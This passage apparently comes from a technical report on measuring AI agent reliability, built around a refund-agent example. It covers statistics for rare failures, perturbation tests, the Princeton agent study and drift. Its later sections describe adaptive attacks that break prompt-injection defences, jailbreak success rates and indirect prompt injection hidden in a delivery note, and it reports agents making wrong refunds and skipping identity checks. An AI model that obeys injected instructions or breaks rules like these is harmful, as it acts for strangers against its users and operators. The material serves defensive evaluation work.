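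Runs of the same task are often not independent. Suppose the shop runs 50 tasks five times each. The formula treats these as 250 independent results and gives a standard error of 2.5 points for both A and B. That is right for B, but A's result on a task never changes, so the four extra runs add no information and the shop has only 50 independent results. To correct for this, the shop can treat each task as a cluster. It calculates each task's success rate, takes the standard deviation of those rates across tasks, and divides by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives 5.7 points for A and still 2.5 for B. The same correction applies to ten questions about one document or fifty conversations adapted from one template.

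The clustered figure describes uncertainty about other tasks of the same kind. If the shop cared only about those 50 tasks, A's average would have no sampling error. A report should therefore state which population its standard error refers to.

Failures can also cluster over time. Pan and colleagues studied how often driverless cars being tested in California dropped out of autonomous mode between late 2017 and late 2019. When they treated these events as independent, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the apparent improvement could have been chance.

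Comparing two agents on the same tasks needs fewer runs than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose a new version, as consistent as A, solves everything A solves plus five more of the 50 tasks. If the shop had tested the two on different sets of tasks, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 7 points. Because both ran on the same tasks, the shop can calculate the difference on each task, which lowers the standard error to about 4 points.

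Testers can also stop once their estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that keeps running tasks where uncertainty is high and stops elsewhere. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, which sets out the method, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs in an evaluation of 200 items with ten repeats, without changing the overall conclusions. These savings help most when a tester wants an average, but showing that failures are very rare still takes a great many runs.

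### After a test with no failures

Suppose the refund agent passes all 300 test conversations. The standard-error formula then gives zero, as though the shop could be certain that its agent never fails. A more useful calculation looks for the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test. An agent with failure rate *f* passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

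upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs only 4.9% of the time, so the shop can reasonably claim a failure rate below 1%. At a million uses a day, even a small rate can mean many failures.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
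|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The last column gives averages. At a rate of one in a million, failures average one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have none and others have several.

To claim a failure rate below 1%, the shop needs 299 runs with no failures or 473 with one. It should choose the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will overstate the agent's reliability. If the shop fixes a fault, it can't rerun the same 300 conversations and claim the limit for a test with no failures. The engineers have now seen those conversations, so the repaired agent needs new ones.

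The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader detects every failure. If the 300 runs were 30 conversations repeated ten times each, the shop might have only 30 independent results, and the limit would rise to 9.5%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles.

### Why testing alone cannot establish ultra-low failure rates

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than a shop does. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous testing on one rig, or 34 years on ten thousand identical rigs.

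Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could avoid the enormous amount of testing needed to measure very low failure rates. Models that extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix faults also needed too much data at such low rates.

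Redundancy was another hope, but it depends on programs failing independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, however, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing independence at such low rates would take an infeasible amount of testing. The problem is at least as serious for AI models. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their reliabilities. A shop that has a second copy of its agent check every refund should therefore expect the checker to miss many of the first agent's errors.

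In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if a system has run for some time without failing, a person with no prior opinion should give it only about a one-half chance of running for the same time again without failing. Anyone who wants much more confidence than that needs another source for it, such as a mathematical proof or a very simple design, and they doubted that those sources could provide enough.

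The argument applies only to testing, and it is weaker for systems that can tolerate a higher failure rate. Chatbot conversations are much easier to run in parallel than flight hours. Three million simulated conversations at ten cents each would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. Checking them is harder, because a person spending one minute on each would need about 28 years of full-time work. If a model did the checking, its mistakes might be far more common than the failures it was looking for.

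A designer can also reduce how much depends on the model's reliability. If a shop's payment service caps each refund, the shop can rule out overpayments by testing only the cap, which is ordinary software and much easier to check than the model.

### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

A developer with access to a model can do better than run it repeatedly and count the failures. Each run shows only a pass or a failure, but the model has some probability of giving a particular bad answer to a particular question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can pass every test on a question even when the elicitation probability is one in a thousand.

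Most questions have very low probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The researchers measured how the highest values grow as a test set gets bigger, then extended the trend to the much larger number of questions a model would face after release. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. The line comes from extreme value theory, which is also used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

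For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the top 1% start at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% start at 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in rarity cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 2.7 and then 1.8. Among 100,000 questions, the developer should therefore expect one that draws the bad answer about once in 60 attempts, although the worst question in the test drew it only about once in 10,000.

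Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% were, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its tail.

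Their forecasts depend on the strong assumptions that the trend continues beyond the data and that the ten highest scores represent the tail. Another test set of the same size might have a rather different ten. The researchers checked the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. In most experiments they also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because this took little computation, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

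Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to address the problem of the fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Only someone with access to the model's parameters can use it.

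Other methods use the original model alone. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps, so that a one-in-a-million failure might become three steps of one in 100. The method targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is impractical.

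All of these methods need a judge to recognise a failure, and the judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them at temperature zero, but after 10,000 samples of each request, the judge found at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once. Some of the 74.0% could therefore be the judge's mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges make them.

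### Whether the tests resemble real use

The zero-failure limit and the forecasts depend most on the assumption that the test cases are drawn from the same population as real use. A viral video about battery fires could suddenly make questions about overheating chargers common. If only three of the shop's 300 failure-free conversations were about this, the upper limit on the failure rate for those questions is 63%.

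Small changes in wording can also greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. They then used one part of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst cases in another part. But they divided the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both parts, which made the prediction easier than it would be for new users with new requests.

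Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment questions from the same source. They suggest using past conversations or a small trial release to make test questions match real use, and note that this fails if people change how they use the model. Attackers change their use deliberately, dropping requests that fail and refining those that almost work. A failure rate measured on ordinary customers' requests therefore gives no upper bound on how often an attacker will succeed.

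Only live use is certain to provide cases that match live use, and it provides them quickly. A service with a million uses a day passes 30,000 in about 43 minutes. Those runs can support an upper limit of one failure in 10,000 only if someone would have noticed any failures, which would already have affected customers. A developer can release a model to a small share of users first, so that fewer people are exposed to failures while evidence accumulates.

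## Performance when wording, tools or data change

A shop's customers will phrase their requests to an AI model differently over time, and its payment service may rename a field. Perturbation testing measures the effect of such ordinary changes before they happen. Testers alter a test in a way that should leave the right answers unchanged, then measure how far performance falls. Deliberately hostile inputs need separate tests, because an attacker searches for whichever change does the most damage.

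### Changing one thing and rerunning the test

Suppose the shop has 200 test conversations with known right outcomes, and its agent handles 170 of them correctly (85%). The shop picks one change, such as renaming the database field `purchase_date` to `purchaseDate`, and applies it to every conversation. It then runs the agent again with the same model, instructions and budget. If the agent now handles 153 correctly (76.5%), then

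robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before = 76.5 ÷ 85 = 0.90

Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio but cap it at 1, so an agent that does better after the change counts as fully robust. Chance raises some results and lowers others, and the cap removes only the gains above 1. This biases the average, so even an agent that the change doesn't affect will score slightly under 1 on average.

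The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If the new field name breaks 20 conversations and fixes 20 others, the ratio is 1 even though a fifth of the outcomes changed. The shop should therefore compare results conversation by conversation. It also has to allow for outcomes that change when the same test is repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks under unchanged conditions, and the scores changed on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. The amount of this variation is itself uncertain, because in a separate set of Sonnet runs, on the 87 tasks from which those 50 came, scores changed on only 25%.

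In those reruns, tasks that an agent had passed tended to score lower the second time, and tasks it had failed tended to score higher, because luck had helped decide the first result. A shop that reworded only the conversations its agent had already handled correctly would therefore see a drop even if the wording made no difference. It should run all the original conversations several times and compare the reworded versions with the average score from those runs.

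### Choosing changes that keep the answer the same

To test the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task. They defined four strengths of rewording. The mildest swapped synonyms, and the strongest imitated how people type, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. They used the strongest for their main results. Where a language model played the customer, it could be told to keep the same style for the whole conversation.

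Rewording a task without altering it is hard. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording mentions that the tower is in France and then asks about Paris, which makes the test easier by removing two reasoning steps. In another example, a traveller has three checked bags, but one rewording mentions three bags without saying they are checked, which makes the task ambiguous. Someone should therefore read a sample of the rewordings before trusting the ratio.

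Format changes alter what the agent's tools return but leave the request the same. In the Princeton tests of an airline agent, the researchers changed `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, and wrapped the whole response in an extra layer of labels. They also renamed the inputs the tools expected, and used a program to translate the agent's calls back so that the database worked as before. Dates need particular care because Americans read 03/04 as 4 March and Europeans read it as 3 April.

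### Testing without an answer key

Calculating the robustness ratio requires the right answers, which most of the shop's logged conversations don't include. Metamorphic testing doesn't require them, because it checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the right relation to each other. Software engineers developed it for programs whose correct output is hard to work out independently. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program gives the same value for 1.234 and for π − 1.234.

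For the refund agent, the shop could check four relations:

- If the customer's name changes, the decision stays the same.
- If the purchase date moves ten days further into the past, a refusal for lateness remains a refusal.
- If the price of the item doubles, the refund doubles.
- If the purchase date moves from 29 days ago to 31, an approval becomes a refusal.

An agent that refused everyone would pass the first three tests and fail only the last. Metamorphic tests look for contradictions between an agent's answers, so they can miss errors that the agent makes consistently. For example, none of these tests would detect an agent that wrongly withheld 10% of every refund, because its refunds would still double when the price doubled.

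Outcomes also vary by chance. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, two runs of the same task will have different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If 35% of outcomes differ after a change of name, nearly all of that is ordinary inconsistency, so the shop needs to know how often outcomes differ for identical inputs before it can attribute a difference to the name.

### The Princeton agent study

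Rabanser and colleagues combined perturbation tests with repeated runs in a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, at three levels of difficulty, that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. They used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answer keys had passed an audit.

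Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model had that setting. The researchers then tested each agent with the rewordings, the changed formats, and faults injected into its tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o check the logs for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

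From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence indicates when it will fail) and safety (how often and how seriously it breaks rules). The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

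Comparing three of the agents shows where the gains came from. Their τ-bench scores below are from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page and the *taubench airline* pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| τ-bench measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
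| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Telling its successes from its failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

The rise from 0.70 to 0.89 is not obviously small, since it cut the distance from a perfect score by nearly two thirds, while the share of failed tasks fell by about three quarters. But more than four fifths of the gain came from predictability, and none came from robustness. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model from a different company, so the comparison also exaggerates progress between similar models. On GAIA, Princeton University's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a reliability of only 0.79, and the tracker reports that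 neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable there than its predecessor. The claim that reliability has barely improved therefore fits GAIA, and consistency in particular, much better than it fits τ-bench as a whole.

**Consistency.** Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their costs also varied a lot on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. An earlier version of the study, covering 14 models, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task that an agent passed on some runs and failed on others. The researchers corrected the error after readers pointed it out, and the combined scores now range from 0.55 to 0.87.

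**Predictability.** Older models were often badly overconfident, while newer ones, particularly Claude models, state confidence much closer to their real success rate. Even accurate average confidence may not show which tasks a model will fail. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which refunds to check. Newer models' confidence separates successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The researchers at Princeton University told NIST that faulty answer keys distort these measures especially badly, because a confident agent looks overconfident when its right answer is marked wrong. Predictability rose for almost every agent when the researchers used only the audited τ-bench tasks.

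**Safety.** The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a problem for a shop that wants an agent to handle refunds. The remaining violations were not clearly milder. The researchers score the worst violation in each task 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. However, GPT-5.5 had few violations to average, and all these results depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

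Across the 15 agents in the tracker, tool faults reduced accuracy by an average of about 3%, changed formats by 5% and rewording by 14%. Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. τ-bench's airline agent has a short list of tools, so a slightly different reading of a request usually leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and every later step builds on it.

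Differences between individual agents are much less certain. GPT-5.2's rewording score of 0.87 on τ-bench amounts to losing about two of the 26 tasks. The pattern across all 15 agents is better evidence than any one agent's score, though a flaw in the rewordings would affect every agent.

### Why tool faults did so little damage

The result for tool faults owes a lot to the way the researchers injected them. Most of the faults were timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had sent too many requests. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that end in a fault the agent has to deal with is therefore

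0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about one call in 48. On a task with ten tool calls, 81% of runs would contain no such fault, compared with 11% if there were no retries. An agent that gave up at its first error would still keep about 81% of its accuracy. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well when tools break.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test, in which each call to a simulated service had up to a 60% chance of a fault. Thirty per cent of the faults were only delays of two to four seconds, so 42% of calls returned an error at the highest setting. As faults increased, the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best and still completed 56.5% of tasks all three times at the highest setting. Good performance without faults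 was a poor guide to how well a model held up. Gemini 3.1 Pro started ahead of GLM-5-Turbo but lost nearly twice as much as faults increased. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar finding from ReliabilityBench, which combines rewording with tool faults. Neither larger models nor more complex agent designs guaranteed greater reliability under these conditions.

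In the Princeton pseudocode, a call that fails never runs. In the shop's double refund, however, the payment went through and only the confirmation was late. Engineers call this kind of failure non-atomic because the action can take effect even though the call appears to have failed. Trying again is a sensible response to an ordinary timeout, but here it can repeat the action.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested this kind of fault. On a task that involved activating a customer's account, an unprotected agent succeeded in 92% of runs when faults were mild and 64% when they were severe. With a wrapper, a layer of software that verified its tool calls, the agent succeeded in every run, however severe the faults. On an invoicing task, the unprotected agent already succeeded at least 96% of the time, which left little room for improvement.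 The wrapper helped most where repeating an action does harm, such as sending a customer the same message twice. The shop's fault test should therefore include payments that succeed without confirmation, and should count duplicate refunds as well as completed tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that most agents scored close to the maximum on the tests of faults and format changes, so these scores do little to distinguish the agents. They want benchmarks that automatically generate harder changes, such as a new version of a tool's interface or a reorganised database.

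### Whether more capable models make these tests redundant

Unless an agent is perfectly accurate, its accuracy figure doesn't show whether its failures are confined to a fixed set of tasks. The case for making models reliable simply by making them more capable is that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but regard it as empty in practice, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

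The objection gets stronger as agents become more accurate. For an agent with average accuracy *a*, the outcome-consistency score can't fall below (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is only 0.36, which leaves a wide range of possible scores. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so the objection is largely right about consistency as agents approach 99%. It is weaker for robustness, because an agent can be right on 99% of a fixed test and still do badly when customers phrase things differently.

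In *New Paper*, their own summary of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They also give the best argument against their view, which is that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they present this as a guess.

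A later experiment gives the objection some support. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton measures to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. It ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, through the company's Codex CLI coding tool, with five extra trials each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. But the sample was only five closely related models, and the experiment didn't repeat the tests of rewording and faults.

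The same agents were very underconfident, whereas most agents in the Princeton study were overconfident on τ-bench. The Codex agents, like most agents on τ-bench, struggled to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident therefore seems to depend on the task, the scaffold or both. The Princeton study can't separate these effects because it used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Its newest model dates from May 2026, so it provides no evidence about later models. It also ran models at temperature zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher temperature.

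The researchers also respond to the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful, so they suggest that deployers choose the measures that suit the product.

### Drift after release

Perturbation tests cover changes that a tester thought of. After release, the inputs and surroundings also change in unplanned ways, which engineers call drift. In covariate drift, only the inputs change, as when more of a shop's customers ask about returning gifts after Christmas. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14.

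If the shop keeps separate scores for each kind of request, it can estimate the effect of covariate drift by reweighting them to match the new mix of requests. Suppose the agent handles 98% of ordinary returns correctly but only 80% of questions about gifts, and gifts make up 10% of conversations. Its failure rate is then 3.8%. If the share of gift questions rises to 40%, the failure rate becomes 9.2%, although the agent hasn't changed. The estimate works only while the agent's success rate for each kind of request stays the same. Reweighting doesn't work for concept drift, because the old answer key is now wrong, so the shop has to write new tests.

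Pan and colleagues recommend that operators monitor a live system continuously and set triggers for retesting it. Systems that learn from their own experience are harder to manage because they can change themselves. Pan and colleagues recommend that the operator treat each change the system keeps as a new version and qualify it again.

Researchers studied this problem in image recognition long before there were language-model agents. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, added blur, noise, fog and other damage to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. Researchers could then measure how quickly the accuracy of a model trained on clean photographs fell as the damage got worse. Benchmarks like this encouraged developers to train models for robustness, which raised the question of whether making a model more robust to one kind of change also makes it more robust to others.

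CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford study of this question. The researchers tested more than 500 image models that identified animal species, classified cancer in medical images or recognised types of land in satellite pictures. They measured accuracy on images like the training images, accuracy on slightly different ones (such as scans from another hospital's equipment), the ability to flag images unlike anything in training, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering.

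Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five properties. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images made models better on slightly different images, but didn't clearly improve their calibration or their ability to spot unfamiliar images. This is partly reassuring, because a developer can apparently improve one property without damaging the rest. But a laboratory test doesn't directly measure real-world performance either, so a gain on the test may leave it unchanged, as it did the other four properties.

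Pre-training was the main exception. Models trained first on a large, loosely related dataset and then on the task itself did better on the robustness measures but were slightly less accurate on familiar images. Pre-training on images together with text worked best. Developers already pre-train language models on enormous collections of text, so they can't expect the same improvement from adopting the method. In the Princeton study, calibration improved across generations of language models, but consistency barely changed.

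## Inputs chosen to make a model fail

A dishonest customer can rewrite a claim until the refund agent accepts one version, and a stranger can leave text where the agent will read it. An agent that handles nearly every ordinary change in its input may still fail every time against people who are trying to make it fail.

### The average and the worst case

Average-case robustness is the expected accuracy when the change is a random pick from a set of allowed changes. Worst-case robustness is the accuracy when somebody picks the most damaging change in the set for each input. With a fixed list of changes,

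average-case robustness = the share of changes the model handles correctly, averaged over the inputs

worst-case robustness = the share of inputs for which the model handles every change correctly

Suppose the shop has 200 test conversations and 100 acceptable wordings of each. In every conversation, the agent handles 99 wordings correctly and fails on one. Its average-case robustness is 99% and its worst-case robustness is zero. Honest customers will use a wording that fails in about one in 100 conversations, but somebody who can try all 100 wordings will always find it.

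The system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, gives success rates for attacks both per attempt and per scenario. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios in which a coding agent reads material that the attacker controls. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, it would have succeeded in about 27, so the weaknesses must be concentrated in a minority of scenarios. An attacker who learns which ones will succeed much more often than 0.56% of the time.

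Testers cannot try every possible wording, so a measured worst case is only the worst they found, and a report should state how many attempts they had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain harmful help. When testers have *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

### Adversarial examples in images

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers first studied these closely in image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an attacker can usually change the label a classifier gives a photograph by making an alteration too small for a person to see.

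The most successful practical defence at the time was adversarial training. During training, the developer searches for altered images that fool the model and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because a model that resists one attack may still be fooled by another. Stronger attacks later broke many published defences.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

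A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may stop few others. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works, and they judge a defence by the strongest attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 12 published defences for language models. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard set but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

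The testers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken but not how much breaking them costs. A shop might be satisfied with a defence that costs more to break than a refund is worth. The testers also tried each defence alone, while a product can combine several.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, shows how a fixed test can make a defence look more effective than it is. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, and a filter called PIGuard cut that to zero. AutoDojo's attacks still got past the filter 8.2% of the time. The filter also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about two fifths, while giving rather little protection against an attacker who adapts.

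A test in which no attack succeeds needs the same scrutiny. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they worked in a web browser. None succeeded, though the 95% interval for the success rate runs up to 2.6%. The attacks were handwritten templates, and Saban attributes the high success rates in earlier papers largely to text that a program had optimised. The result therefore applies to people who reuse known templates and is little evidence about those who adapt their attacks. It also didn't carry over to a coding benchmark, where handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time.

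Anthropic's coding test is only partly adaptive by this standard, because the automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models. Anthropic was still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

### A guarantee for image classifiers

Some researchers tried to escape the cycle of defences and stronger attacks by proving that no small change could alter a model's answer. Cohen and colleagues analysed one such method, randomised smoothing, which works with any image classifier. A program makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

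If the winning label has probability *p* on a noisy copy, and *p* is above one half, the answer can't change as long as the alteration to the photograph is smaller than

radius = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share *p* of the area under a bell curve to lie to its left. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

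The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, cat and dog. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original photograph, and an attacker who alters the photograph shifts the whole cloud. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of the original cloud "cat". Among all classifiers that do so, which would lose cat votes fastest as the cloud moves? It is one with a flat boundary straight across the direction of movement and exactly 1% of the original cloud beyond it. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the photograph, a distance of 1.16. After an alteration of size *d*, the share of cat votes is therefore at least

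Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. This gives 91% for an alteration of 0.5, 63% for 1.0 and exactly 50% at the radius. Any other classifier with the same *p* keeps at least as many votes, so "cat" still wins anywhere inside the radius. The argument needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from *p* alone.

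The program has to estimate *p* from a sample. By the arithmetic for tests with no failures, if 299 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 1.8 million copies, all with the same label. Adding more noise also widens the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

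| Radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These alterations are small. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of that range each. Covering part of the picture could easily exceed that radius.

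### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to language

A customer's message has no pixel values that a program could change slightly. The number of words that differ between two messages is also a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. "Refund this order" and "Don't refund this order" differ by one word, while two polite versions of the same request may share hardly any words. Voting needs a short list of possible answers. It could work for a decision to refund or refuse, but a thousand noisy copies of a request for a letter would produce a thousand different letters. A guarantee that covers only small changes would not cover an email that a stranger writes for an agent to read, because the stranger can write anything.

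Attempts to certify language models have therefore aimed for weaker guarantees. In one design, a program deletes successively longer pieces from the end of a request, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has only added text at the end of a harmful request, up to a set length, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The program therefore catches the altered request at least as often as the filter would have caught the original. This proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request. Checking many versions also raises the number of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts could block up to 20% of legitimate requests if it checks 20 versions of each.

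### Prompt injection

Suppose someone writes an instruction to the refund agent in a courier's delivery note, which the agent then reads. If the agent follows it, it has taken an order from someone who is neither the shop nor the customer. This is prompt injection, specifically indirect prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, it harms an innocent user. It is possible because a language model receives the shop's policy, the customer's message and the courier's note as one sequence of text, and has to infer which parts to follow.

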